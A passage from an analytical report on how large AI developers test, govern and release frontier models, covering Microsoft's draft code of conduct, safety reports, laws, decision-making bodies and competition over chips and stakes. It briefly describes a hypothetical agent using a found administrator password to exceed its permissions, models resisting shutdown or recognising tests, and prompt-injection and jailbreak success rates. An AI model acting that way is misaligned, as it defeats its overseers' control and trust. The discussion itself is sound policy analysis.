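| Attack that adapts to the answers | 26.8% | 26.4% | 25.1% | 32.3% |

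These tests measure how often a model refuses, but not how much harm it could do when it fails to refuse, as it did in about a quarter of the adaptive attacks. Microsoft's report describes structured dangerous-capability evaluations as "out of scope for this release". It also excludes *uplift* studies, which compare how well people do a dangerous task with and without the model. The in-house testers also didn't test the model's use of software tools, although Microsoft had trained it to use them.

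In July 2023, Microsoft voluntarily committed to having independent outside experts test its own new and highly capable models before release, including for dangerous capabilities (Microsoft, 2023). It brought in outside firms for MAI-Thinking-1, but the published testing doesn't include dangerous capabilities.

Microsoft could argue that MAI-Thinking-1 did not need deeper tests, because the company's framework requires them only for models that reach a certain level in a quick first check of general ability, and stronger models were already on sale. Publishing the result of that first check would answer most of the criticism. The argument will be harder to make for a finished version of MAI-Base-2, which Suleyman says rivals the base of a leading OpenAI model.

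### The draft Code of Conduct

In September 2026 Microsoft published a 37-page draft code for how its models should behave and opened a public consultation through Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI in practice* (2026). Revell's *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (2026) summarised the code as an effort to keep meaningful human control over superintelligence. Suleyman described it as a constitution of sorts for future models, according to Reuters' *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026).

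Unlike a framework, which sets rules for the company, Microsoft's draft code of conduct sets rules for the model. It ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026). If the rules block a task, the model must fail at the task rather than work around them. For example, an agent moving a company's files overnight might find that it lacks permission for one folder. Under the code, it should stop and report this, even if it has found an administrator's password that would let it finish.

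Models must also accept being shut down. They may not hide their reasoning either, according to *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown* (Bishop, 2026). The two rules support each other, because people can only stop a model in time if they can see what it is about to do.

Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training. A revised version is due to guide development from 2027. The code therefore had no effect on MAI-Thinking-1, and probably none on the coding and security models that Microsoft released in November.

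Publishing a code before training a model on it lets outsiders find mistakes while they are still easy to correct. *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that Microsoft asked outsiders for comments. A plain rule such as "accept shutdown" also gives auditors something to test, unlike the word "humanist" on its own.

Sceptics had already called the humanist label marketing. Gizmodo described it in June as a slogan Microsoft uses to position itself. A more serious objection is that a model trained to obey is only as safe as the people it obeys. Microsoft's order of priorities protects well against a model with bad aims, but less well against an authorised person with bad aims. Anthropic's constitution, which it published in January 2026 and already uses to train its Claude models, also puts human oversight first but relies more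 on the model's own ethical judgement.

Once Microsoft has trained a model on the code, it will have to show that the model follows it. Even if a model accepts shutdown in all of 3,000 tests, Microsoft can be only about 95% confident that the real rate of resistance is below 0.1%, which would still allow up to a thousand failures in a million shutdowns. This assurance is worth little if the model recognises the tests. Meta has promised to publish a similar document, which will cover shutdown, and to report how well its models follow it. Microsoft's customers could reasonably ask for the same.

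### Safety reports that came late or left things out

Safety reports are the main way for outsiders to learn whether a company followed its framework. Several have appeared after the public was already using the models they cover.

| Model | Release | Safety report |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025, as a preview | About three weeks later |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | About six weeks later |
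| Muse Spark | 8 April 2026 | 28 April 2026 |
| MAI-Thinking-1 | June 2026 | Same month, without dangerous-capability tests |
| Muse Wonder | 12 October 2026 | Short model card at release; fuller report promised |

Meta's framework requires a report "in a timely manner in connection with the deployment", which is loose enough to allow a 20-day delay. Meta had finished its assessment before the release, and it outlined Muse Spark's safety results at launch, as Fortune (2026) reported. But outsiders couldn't examine the evidence until nearly three weeks later, too late for an objection to affect the launch.

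Meta reached much the same conclusion about Muse Wonder as about Muse Spark. *Meta outlines Muse Wonder safeguards for AI agents acting on your behalf* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Meta couldn't rule out high chemical and biological risk without safeguards, but rated the remaining risk moderate or lower with them. Meta called Muse Wonder its "most aligned model to date" and said a full report with more safety evaluations would follow soon. That report should show whether Meta has fixed the weaknesses it found in April. In one test of *prompt injection*, where an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email that an agent reads, attacks on Muse Spark succeeded 11.7% of the time, compared with 0.2% for Claude Opus 4.6.

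Meta has otherwise published a good deal. Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* covers a version of Muse Spark that uses several agents at once, and Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* covers July's update. In September, Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark 1.3* (2026) announced the model without its most powerful reasoning mode, which was to follow once Meta had finished further safety tests. Meta already expected to release the mode "shortly", so it evidently expected to pass. Still, the delay suggests that Meta didn't treat the tests as a formality.

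Google did better with Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, when it published a report under its framework at launch. For Gemini 4, it helps to check which version a report covers, because Google released Argon, Carbon and Neon within about two months, and test results for one may not hold for the next. For a new Grok model, the MASK score is a good first check, because xAI has set itself a limit on that score and Grok 4.1 came within a point of it.

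### Independent grades

Two groups have graded the companies using quite different criteria. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, asks independent experts to grade each company in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance, and information sharing. In the December 2025 edition of its AI Safety Index, Anthropic and OpenAI got a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and xAI and Meta a D. No company got better than a D for existential safety, which covers plans for controlling AI that is smarter than people. The index didn't grade Microsoft or Amazon.

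SaferAI, a French non-profit, assesses only the written frameworks. In a study published the same month, it scored twelve of them on 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that followed the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52%, so firms could improve a lot by adopting what others already do.

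A framework's mark doesn't prove whether a company is careful or keeps its word. The Institute's index comes closer to measuring conduct, but it relies more on the experts' judgement. Both sets of marks predate Meta's new framework and Anthropic's looser policy. Meta would probably now score higher on sharing information because of its 2026 reports.

### What the law now requires

Until recently, a company that broke its own framework risked only embarrassment. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it. They must also publish a report when they release a new frontier model, tell the state about serious incidents, and send it summaries of the risks from models they use internally. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, while California usually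 gives them 15 days.

SB 53 largely lets the company decide what its framework says, which gives the company's lawyers a reason to choose vague wording such as "where appropriate" over specific numbers. The fines are also small, with a maximum of $1 million per violation, about what Meta spends on capital expenditure every four minutes this year.

The European Union's AI Act has more force. Since August 2026, the European Commission can fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its annual worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Meta, 3% would be nearly $8 billion if its revenue stayed at the latest quarterly level for a year. Developers can show that they comply by following a code of practice, which Google, Microsoft, Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic have signed. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. The Act still applies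 to Meta, which has to show that it complies in some other way.

All these laws use training compute to decide which models need the strictest treatment. The table compares their thresholds with the training section's estimates for Microsoft's base models.

| Law | Threshold | MAI-Base-1 (about 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP) | MAI-Base-2 (about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, stricter duties | 10²⁵ FLOP | 70% of the threshold | 5 times the threshold |
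| SB 53 and RAISE Act | 10²⁶ FLOP | 7% of the threshold | Half the threshold |

The estimates leave out reinforcement learning, which counts towards the totals, so MAI-Thinking-1 may have crossed the European threshold, though it was almost certainly far below the American one. MAI-Base-2 would reach the American threshold only if post-training took as much compute as pre-training. Microsoft may have built a model close to OpenAI's without becoming subject to California's main duties, unless it has trained something larger. Efficient training makes this more likely. If MAI-Base-2 really needed only a quarter of its rival's compute, it is as capable as a 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP model but falls under the rules for a much smaller one.

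The newest commitments are voluntary. On 29 September 2026, several developers signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. According to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), six companies (Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI's owner, SpaceX) have since agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Microsoft and Amazon are not among the six. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

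The auditors will therefore start work a month before the standards are due, and the companies will choose and pay them. An audit could still reveal much more than a company's own report if the auditor is allowed to examine unreleased models, see tests the company failed, and publish its conclusions without the company's approval.

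## Deciding who inside the company can stop a release

A worrying test result protects people only if someone who sees it can hold the model back. At Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, the company's own managers have that power. The companies differ in how much they publish about these managers and in how close the managers are to the people who build the models.

| Company | Who runs the tests | Who advises | Who decides | The decider's link to the builders |
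|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Google DeepMind and other Google safety teams | AGI Futures Council, AGI Safety Council | Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum | Part of the unit that builds the models |
| Microsoft | Microsoft AI's testers and a separate red team | Staff who prepare a recommendation | Executives in charge of AI governance, or their delegates | Separate on paper |
| Meta | Staff under the Director of Alignment and Risk | Research, product and specialist reviewers | Chief AI Officer | Runs the unit |
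| Amazon | An evaluation team | Security and legal staff | Senior leadership | Includes the builders' own boss |

### Who decides at each company

Meta is the most specific about who decides. Its chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, and its Director of Alignment and Risk together rate a model's danger before safeguards are added. Once safeguards are in place, either may ask for more tests or better protection, but Meta's framework requires Wang's approval for a release. The director works for Wang, whose job is to produce competitive models. If the two disagree, nothing in the framework stops Wang from releasing the model. Meta is also drafting a procedure for employees to report breaches, anonymously if they wish. Every report will go to an internal governance team, the director and Wang, even if the complaint is about Wang.

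Microsoft separates the roles better. Under its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), staff have to argue that the model's risk is now low or medium, that its benefits outweigh the remaining risk, and that the safeguards will work. The executives responsible for AI governance then make the final decision. They also judge whether the testers tried in good faith to find out everything the model can do. But Microsoft doesn't name these executives, and it lets them "or their delegates" decide without limiting who the delegates can be.

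They may also see few models. Only a model that does well enough in Microsoft's first check of general ability gets the deeper assessment they rely on, so MAI-Thinking-1 probably never reached them in this form.

In 2023 Microsoft shared the power to stop a release with OpenAI through a joint Deployment Safety Board. The board reviewed models that crossed agreed capability thresholds before they were first released, according to Futurum Group's *Microsoft’s AI Safety Policies*. Even a board with real authority can stop only the launches that someone brings to it. The New York Times reported in 2024 that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 on Bing users in India without waiting for the board's approval. Microsoft denied this at first and then confirmed it.

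Under Amazon's *Frontier Model Safety Framework*, testers report any model that crosses a threshold to the senior vice-president in charge of the model's developers, the chief security officer and the company's lawyers. Senior leaders then approve the safeguards and decide whether to launch. Unlike the senior vice-president, the chief security officer isn't responsible for shipping the model, but Amazon hasn't published what happens if the chief security officer objects and the others don't.

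Google has described the most committees but disclosed little about how they work. The Launch Review forum "approves model releases", according to Google's *Progress Report* (2026), but Google hasn't published who sits on it or whether one member can block a launch. The AGI Futures Council, made up of senior managers and Alphabet directors, only makes recommendations. The AGI Safety Council also only makes recommendations, and it works with a separate internal review group, the Responsibility and Safety Council. DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg was leading the AGI Safety Council when Google DeepMind (2025) described it.

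Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) doesn't connect these bodies. It requires "the appropriate governance function" to accept the remaining risk before a release but doesn't identify that function. A newsletter analysis, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calls the new section on governance "thin".

### Google moves its responsibility team

In September 2026 Google was due to move about 90 people who assess AI risks out of DeepMind and into global affairs, the division that handles lobbying and public policy. Their work included testing models for chemical, biological and nuclear dangers. Some feared losing contact with Gemini's developers, which would make it harder to know what to test. Several asked to transfer to research teams staying in DeepMind, and Google refused, according to Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*,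 which summarises a Wall Street Journal report. Google said that bringing its responsibility teams closer together would strengthen their influence on safety.

Two years earlier, Google had argued the opposite. It announced in *Building for our AI future* that responsible-AI teams were joining DeepMind "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled".

Testers outside DeepMind no longer depend on the head of the unit for their budgets and promotions. But global affairs is poorly placed to give them independence, because its executives have to defend Google to governments and have their own reasons to dislike a damaging result. A team that reported to the board's audit committee would avoid both problems, provided it kept its access to unreleased models.

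### DeepMind's attempt to become independent

DeepMind's founders, Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman (who now runs Microsoft AI), had worried about Google's control from the start. They sold the company to Google in 2014. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age* that Hassabis made the sale conditional on keeping the technology out of uses such as autonomous weapons.

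DeepMind's leaders then spent years negotiating for more autonomy. Their proposals included a partial spin-out and a legal structure that non-profit groups use (Singh, 2021, *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?*). They reasoned that no single company should control AI as powerful as the kind they hoped to build. Google was covering DeepMind's large losses and wanted to make money from its research, according to The Verge Today. Google ended the talks in April 2021. Instead, an ethics board staffed mostly by Google executives would review DeepMind's work.

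Google's position was reasonable for an owner. It had bought the whole company and paid for its computers, and an independent DeepMind might have refused to help with Google's products. Independence might have meant less than the founders hoped, because a board that could veto a release would still have needed someone to pay for chips. But to overcome a veto, Google would have had to cut funding openly, and outsiders would have noticed.

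Without a separate structure, the founders' conditions depended on Google's goodwill. In February 2025 Google dropped its public pledge not to build AI for weapons. Nolan (2026) reports in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* that in April 2026 Google agreed to let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks for any lawful government purpose. More than 580 employees signed a letter asking Pichai to reconsider. Alex Turner, a safety researcher at DeepMind, resigned in June after months of trying to change the policy from inside.

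Kavukcuoglu, who took over from Hassabis in August, runs DeepMind as a Google senior vice-president, without the title of chief executive. Three engineers told Nolan that this partly absorbs the lab into Google. Google disputes that and says DeepMind keeps separate leadership and research autonomy.

### Who can overrule the executives

Shareholders elect a company's directors, and the directors can dismiss its chief executive. Whether this puts any pressure on the chief executive depends on who holds the shareholder votes.

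At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg does. Ordinary shares carry one vote each, while a second class, which is nearly all his, carries ten. If a founder owns a fraction f of all the shares and all of them are of the ten-vote kind, the founder's share of the votes is

10f / (10f + 1 − f).

If Meta's directors forbade a release that Zuckerberg wanted, he could replace them, because he controls a majority of the shareholder votes. In 2025 he owned about 13.5% of the company, which gave him 61% of the votes. He could sell a third of his stake, down to about 9.1%, before losing his majority. He is also chairman and chief executive.

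Alphabet's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, have ten-vote shares too and together control just over half the votes, so they could overrule Pichai if they agreed with each other. Brin also works on Gemini, and an engineer described him to Nolan as "incredibly hands-on". Elon Musk runs xAI's owner, SpaceX, and holds most of its votes.

Microsoft and Amazon have one vote per share and no controlling owner. Their biggest shareholders are mostly index funds that each hold less than a tenth of the shares, though Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder and executive chairman, has a stake of similar size. The boards can therefore remove the chief executives, Satya Nadella at Microsoft and Andy Jassy at Amazon, but fund managers are much more likely to complain about poor quarterly results than about a missing test for biological risks.

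Founder control can help safety as well as harm it. Zuckerberg could shelve a model that cost billions and keep his job after Meta's share price fell, whereas an ordinary chief executive might be fired. But safety then depends on one person's judgement, since nobody inside the company could stop him from releasing the model.

### What the law allows directors to do

Directors have more freedom to put safety before profit than people often assume. In Delaware, whose law governs many large American companies, judges apply the *business judgment rule*, which means they don't second-guess a decision if the directors informed themselves, acted in good faith and had no personal stake in it. A board that holds a model back for six months can point to the lawsuits, fines and lost customers that an accident would bring. It would get into legal trouble only if it admitted to working against its shareholders'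 financial interests. In 2010 a Delaware judge ruled against the directors of Craigslist, the classified-advertising site, partly because they had more or less admitted this when defending a measure.

Ignoring safety can also be a breach of duty. In 2019 Delaware's supreme court allowed a shareholder's lawsuit to proceed against the directors of Blue Bell, an ice-cream maker whose contaminated products had killed three people. The shareholder alleged that the board had no system for monitoring food safety. Boeing's directors settled a similar case over two 737 MAX crashes for $237.5 million in 2021. Such cases are hard to win because shareholders have to show bad faith rather than carelessness, and it's uncertain how a court would treat one involving AI. Still, directors who never ask about dangerous-capability tests may be taking a bigger legal risk than directors who delay a launch.

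### Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic and OpenAI are both *public benefit corporations*, companies whose directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose. Each also has a body above the company that is meant to protect that purpose.

At Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust can stop a release. Its trustees have no financial interest in the company and elect most of the board. Anthropic disclosed in October 2026 that its founders keep voting power of their own.

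Anthropic's trust, whose members have no direct shareholding, can choose most of the company's directors, a right no platform company has given to such people. But the trust doesn't approve models. Under Anthropic's 2025 safety policy, release decisions were made by the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a co-founder who was also chief science officer. For any particular launch, the people deciding were about as close to the people building the model as they are at Meta.

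OpenAI has the stronger formal check on releases. The non-profit OpenAI Foundation appoints the company's directors, and its safety committee can order a halt to a release. The attorneys general of Delaware and California secured this in October 2025, when OpenAI reorganised. However, almost the same people sit on both boards. Staff pressure can also override a board's formal power. The non-profit's earlier board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 but took him back within five days, after nearly all the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft.

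A committee can only act on problems that somebody reports to it. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October 2026, and the facts of the case remain in dispute. Whatever the reasons, the dismissals might well make colleagues hesitate to raise doubts about the next model.

The Pentagon contracts are another reason not to treat independent labs as a single group. OpenAI signed a deal similar to Google's. When Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk and ordered the military to stop using its products.

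### Whether a platform company can afford to wait

A platform company has other income while it delays a model, employs lawyers and compliance staff who are used to slowing things down, and has more to lose from a scandal than a start-up does. Google had a capable chatbot, LaMDA, in 2021 but kept it from the public. CNBC reported that Jeff Dean, then a senior Google executive, told staff in December 2022 that the company had to be more careful than a small start-up because of its reputation. But ChatGPT had just come out, and the threat to Google's main business ended that caution. Google released its rival chatbot, Bard, about three months later.

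Gemini 3.5 Pro is a more recent test. It missed three release deadlines in 2026 and was still unreleased in early August, while Google's other businesses kept growing. So the company could afford the delay. The people in charge had less room. One engineer told Nolan that the trouble may have hastened the transfer of power away from London, and that Google usually responds to failure with a big reorganisation. An executive who expects that will hesitate to add another month for safety tests, however much cash Alphabet has. (The engineers blamed the delays on weak coding, so they are no evidence of caution about safety.)

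OpenAI, an independent lab, postponed an open-weights model in July 2025 for extra safety tests and released it the next month. Meta held back the strongest mode of Muse Spark 1.3 in September 2026 for the same stated reason. These short delays are encouraging, but both companies expected to release the model eventually. A better test would be whether a company abandons a finished model because it is too dangerous, and no platform company has announced doing so.

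Nobody outside these companies has to approve a release in advance. The European Commission can restrict a model or order its withdrawal, but that power mostly helps once the model is on sale. The auditors promised under the White House accord have no published right to block a release. In July 2026 Hassabis asked the United States to create a watchdog that could screen the most advanced models and coordinate a slowdown if the dangers grew, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). He was still running Google's unit at the time, and he probably would not have asked if he had thought the company's own councils were enough.

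### Questions to put to a company

- Has a safety test ever delayed or cancelled a release, and who made that decision? A delay because the model was bad at coding doesn't count.
- Who can refuse a launch, by name, and who sets that person's pay and budget?
- If the head of safety says no and the head of the unit says yes, does the board hear about it before the launch?
- Do the same rules apply when the company's own engineers start using a model, months before customers do?
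- May the testers speak to outside evaluators without asking permission each time?
- If a controlling shareholder wanted the model released anyway, what could anyone do about it?

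## Effects on competition among AI developers

Google competes with Anthropic for customers, but it also owns part of Anthropic, rents computing power to it and sells Claude models through its cloud. Amazon and Microsoft are in similar positions. An in-house unit may therefore compete with its parent's biggest customers, and taking sales from them can reduce the value of the parent's investments.

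### Who owns, supplies and competes with whom

When Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, Amazon held 14.6% of the company and Google 13.4%, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*. At the offer price, the stakes were worth about $161 billion and $147 billion. Amazon also holds notes that would raise its stake to 23.6% if fully converted, but its contract bars conversion while its stake is above 12%. Amazon also owns roughly 5% of OpenAI after completing a $50 billion investment, according to Insider Monkey's *Amazon (AMZN) Paid $50 Billion for OpenAI*, which cites the Financial Times.

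Anthropic also has to pay Google, Amazon and Microsoft minimum sums even if it doesn't use their cloud capacity. The table includes these minimums, taken from Sean (2026), *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*.

| Company | Stakes in other labs | Computing power it sells to rivals | Its own models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 14.6% of Anthropic, about 5% of OpenAI | At least $110 billion to Anthropic by April 2036 | Nova, Ergo |
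| Google | 13.4% of Anthropic | At least $121.3 billion to Anthropic by July 2033 | Gemini |
| Microsoft | About 27% of OpenAI (October 2025), a smaller stake in Anthropic | $250 billion to OpenAI; at least $44.9 billion to Anthropic by June 2033 | MAI |
| SpaceX | None apart from its own lab, xAI | Up to $120.5 billion to Anthropic; $920 million a month to Google | Grok |

OpenAI brought Microsoft $10 billion of revenue in the quarter to September, about 11% of Microsoft's total (Bishop, 2026, *Bigger than Bing or Xbox*). In the year to June it brought in $24.1 billion, about twice the $11.9 billion that Microsoft had by then paid into OpenAI (陆, 2026, *OpenAI撑起微软七成AI收入，合作背后竞争升温*). Not all of this revenue is profit, because Microsoft has to build data centres to earn it. If Suleyman's models took many customers from OpenAI, Microsoft would lose some of this revenue.

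Outsiders can check only part of the ties between AI developers and their partners. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compared Anthropic's prospectus with its partners' filings from the same year and counted 18 relationships. Each side named the other in only four. Amazon's and Anthropic's valuations of the same notes also differ by $15.7 billion.

### SpaceX rents its chips to competitors

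SpaceX, which bought xAI in early 2026, had planned to train Grok on three linked data-centre sites but ran into trouble at Colossus 1, its first site in Memphis. According to Bloomberg's sources, cited in 凤凰网科技's *SpaceX对外出租AI算力内幕曝光* (2026), the other two sites were more than ten miles away, and ageing network equipment added to the delays between them. Colossus 1 also mixed older and newer chips. Faster chips have to wait for slower ones in a shared training run, so one old site can slow the whole system.

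SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic, at first for $1.25 billion a month (Constantin, 2026, *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*). The two companies have since expanded the deal. Anthropic expected to pay about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX had delivered all the capacity in December, according to Zinner (2026, *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*).

Google signed a similar deal in June for about 110,000 Nvidia GPUs and related equipment, according to 虎嗅网's *SpaceX与Anthropic和谷歌签署超700亿美元算力租赁协议* (2026). It pays $920 million a month from October 2026 to June 2029. That is roughly $11.50 per GPU-hour, nearly seven times the $1.72 cost estimated earlier for a gigawatt site. The comparison is rough because the price covers more than the chips, but the margin is clearly large.

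By November, SpaceX was earning more than half its revenue from renting chips to Anthropic and Google. Musk warned that renting chips might be more profitable than developing new AI, and put some of SpaceX's own projects aside, according to *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (Udinmwen, 2026). The Grok team had already lost much of its staff. Its pre-training team had shrunk from more than 20 people to fewer than five in a year, 虎嗅网 reported in June. According to the same article, xAI had spent months training its coding models on Claude's outputs, and its engineers found ways around the block when Anthropic cut off their access.

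Anthropic gained a lot of computing power from a competitor that couldn't use it well. But either company can cancel on 90 days' notice once the initial periods end in January and March 2027. Musk has said that SpaceX might need the capacity back if computing power becomes very scarce, which is when Anthropic would find it hardest to replace.

### How a supplier can harm a rival it serves

The most obvious danger is that a supplier withholds computing capacity. Anthropic's prospectus warns that cloud companies may put their own needs first, and Google has openly said that it ranks Gemini's needs above those of its cloud customers.

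Whether a supplier profits from withholding computing capacity from a rival depends on what else it could do with the chips. Suppose Google refuses to rent Anthropic the capacity needed for $1 billion of Claude sales. Anthropic's computing costs were 58 cents per dollar of revenue in the third quarter, so at that rate Google would lose about $580 million in rent from Anthropic.

| Effect on Google's profit | Chips would stand idle | Another customer takes the chips |
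|---|---|---|
| Lost profit on rent, at a 30% margin | −$174 million | 0 |
| A quarter of the lost sales go to Gemini, at a 50% margin | +$125 million | +$125 million |
| Google's 13.4% share of $200 million in lost Anthropic profit | −$27 million | −$27 million |
| Total | −$76 million | +$98 million |

Google would normally lose money by turning Anthropic away, but in a chip shortage it could gain, because it would sell the same chips to somebody else. Google's large shareholding in Anthropic discourages this only a little. The shareholding also slightly weakens Google's incentive to win customers from Anthropic by fair means, since Google bears 13.4% of any profit Anthropic loses. Non-voting shares have this effect as much as voting shares do.

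A supplier can also raise a rival's costs without refusing to serve it. About 44% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came through cloud companies' marketplaces, up from 11% in 2023, and the cloud company keeps a fee on each sale. A cloud company that raised this fee would make Claude more expensive than its own model, on which it owes no outside fee.

The marketplaces also give cloud companies information about rival developers' contracts. Anthropic told investors that these companies have "visibility into our pricing and commercial terms". A sales team that knew what a bank pays for Claude could offer the bank a slightly cheaper contract for Gemini. Cloud companies can forbid staff to pass on such information, but outsiders can hardly check whether the staff obey.

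The fourth concern is bundling, in which a company includes an assistant in an office package that customers already need. A rival then has to persuade those customers to pay for an assistant when they already seem to have one for free. A better assistant can still win, but only if the improvement is worth its full price to the customer. In October 2025 Australia's competition authority sued Microsoft for allegedly hiding from subscribers that they could keep a cheaper plan without Copilot.

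The arrangements also have benefits. Amazon and Google had put about $51 billion into Anthropic by the time of the share sale, and without the two companies' money and chips, Anthropic might not have become a leading developer. Google's chips also give Anthropic an alternative to Nvidia. Customers gain when a platform company adds a cheap model of its own, as Microsoft did with MAI Code 2, even if they use it only to bargain with OpenAI.

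A company doesn't always favour an AI lab it partly owns, as Microsoft's dealings with OpenAI show. In 2025 Charles Lamanna, who now runs Office and Copilot, proposed paying Anthropic for models to improve Copilot, though Microsoft already had access to OpenAI's. Lamanna told The Information that this was "heresy" at the time. Copilot now uses Anthropic's models too.

### What the competition authorities found

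The FTC used its power to demand documents in a study of Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. Its staff reported in January 2025 that the investors had received equity or a share of revenue, some rights to be consulted, and some exclusivity. The labs had to spend much of the money on their investors' cloud services. The staff identified three possible harms. Other developers might have more trouble getting chips and skilled people, the labs might have more trouble changing cloud providers, and the investors might learn technical and commercial secrets that nobody else could.

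The study didn't accuse anyone of breaking the law. Andrew Ferguson, now the FTC's chair, supported publishing it but dissented from part of it. According to Lichtenberg, Lina Khan, who ordered the study as chair, said in November 2026 that the stakes create "the deep kind of conflicts" that regulators had worried about.

Britain's CMA reviewed the same partnerships as possible mergers and took none further. In 2024 it found that Google had not gained material influence over Anthropic, and that Amazon's deal with Anthropic was too small in Britain to fall under the merger rules. In March 2025 it concluded that Microsoft had influenced OpenAI since 2019 but had never gained control of it. The CMA added that this finding did not mean the partnership raised no competition concerns. Merger law applies when one company gains influence or control over another, so it is poorly suited to cases where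 a supplier can hurt a customer without controlling it.

The CMA's separate study of cloud computing fits the problem better. It found in July 2025 that Amazon and Microsoft each received up to 40% of British customers' cloud spending and that too few customers switched providers. The CMA's study recommended considering both companies for a newer regime that lets the regulator set rules for a powerful company's conduct before any harm occurs.

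The European Commission also decided in 2024 that Microsoft didn't control OpenAI, and it has since turned to how large technology companies behave. In November 2025 it began examining whether Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds should fall under its strictest rules for digital platforms. The next month it opened a case against Meta for shutting rival AI assistants out of WhatsApp's business service while keeping Meta's own. In February 2026 it told Meta that it intended to order it to give rivals access while the case continued, and Meta then offered them access for a fee. The case concerns a way to reach users that an in-house unit gets directly from its parent and that no independent lab has.

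In the United States, the FTC is conducting a broad investigation of Microsoft, and by February 2026 it was asking competitors about the bundling of AI with Office and Windows. In October 2025, ChatGPT subscribers sued Microsoft, alleging that its exclusive cloud contract had left OpenAI short of computing power and so kept ChatGPT's price up. Microsoft has since given up that exclusivity, which would make a similar claim about current prices harder to argue.

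### Independent labs move into chips and data centres

Labs can reduce their dependence on a cloud company by buying from many suppliers or by building their own computing capacity. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) counts $1.57 trillion of AI computing contracts and attributes 89% of that sum to the two labs. The total includes maximum amounts that the labs may never spend. OpenAI's contract with Oracle, which sells cloud computing but doesn't build frontier models, makes up about $300 billion of it.

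In October 2025 OpenAI announced that it was designing its own accelerators with Broadcom and planned to install ten gigawatts of them by the end of 2029. At the earlier estimate of two kilowatts per accelerator, that would be about five million chips, enough to make the design cost per chip very small. OpenAI also agreed to buy accelerators from AMD and received the right to acquire up to a tenth of AMD's shares as it made those purchases. In November Anthropic announced plans for $50 billion of data centres in Texas and New York with the builder Fluidstack.

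Anthropic leases further equipment from Broadcom. Under an agreement for up to $42 billion, it can pay the rent with notes that normally carry 9% interest, which is added to the debt each quarter, according to Rijo. At that rate, $1 billion of rent left unpaid for five years would become about $1.56 billion. The arrangement is an expensive way to reduce Anthropic's dependence on cloud providers. Some dependence also remains, because Broadcom helps design Google's TPUs and Anthropic expects to spend another $125 billion to $150 billion on TPU capacity between 2028 and 2031.

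Platform companies are building models while the labs are acquiring chips and data centres. A lab with its own accelerators is harder to cut off from computing power, but it takes on fixed costs that a company such as Google can spread over search and advertising. Anthropic owes $69.8 billion on its computing and infrastructure contracts in the year from October 2026, slightly more than a year's revenue at its third-quarter rate. A new developer would need to raise comparable sums before it had customers, which may protect the existing labs from competition better than any contract does.

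### Meta stops giving away its best models

Meta used to limit its rivals' power over prices by giving models away. A company that could run Llama on rented chips had little reason to pay a lab much more than the cost of running it for a model of similar quality. In 2024 Zuckerberg said that Meta could afford this because selling access to models wasn't its business, and that open models would keep it from depending on a competitor's closed ones. The licence did restrict some competitors, since any company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users when Meta released the model had to ask for permission to use it.

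In July 2025 Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". Meta released Muse Spark without open weights in April 2026, and it now charges developers for Muse Wonder. Meta has paid for much larger base models, so it has more to lose by letting competitors run them for free. Safety is another reason for withholding the weights, but because Meta now earns money from selling access, it is hard to tell how much each reason counted.

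Meta still released an open-weight model in August 2026, the small Muse Glimmer. A model of that size can hold down the price of simple tasks such as sorting messages, but does little to limit what a lab can charge for a coding agent. Amazon's much larger Ergo and the large open models from China now do more to limit those prices, as Llama once did. A Western company that wants a strong model it can run itself therefore has fewer American suppliers than it expected in 2024, and Amazon could pull back from open weights as Meta did.

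### A model of an AI race

More competition usually benefits customers, but it may also push developers to release models before making them safe. The best-known model of this problem is *Racing to the Precipice*, which Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman wrote in 2013 and published in a journal in 2016. It makes these assumptions:

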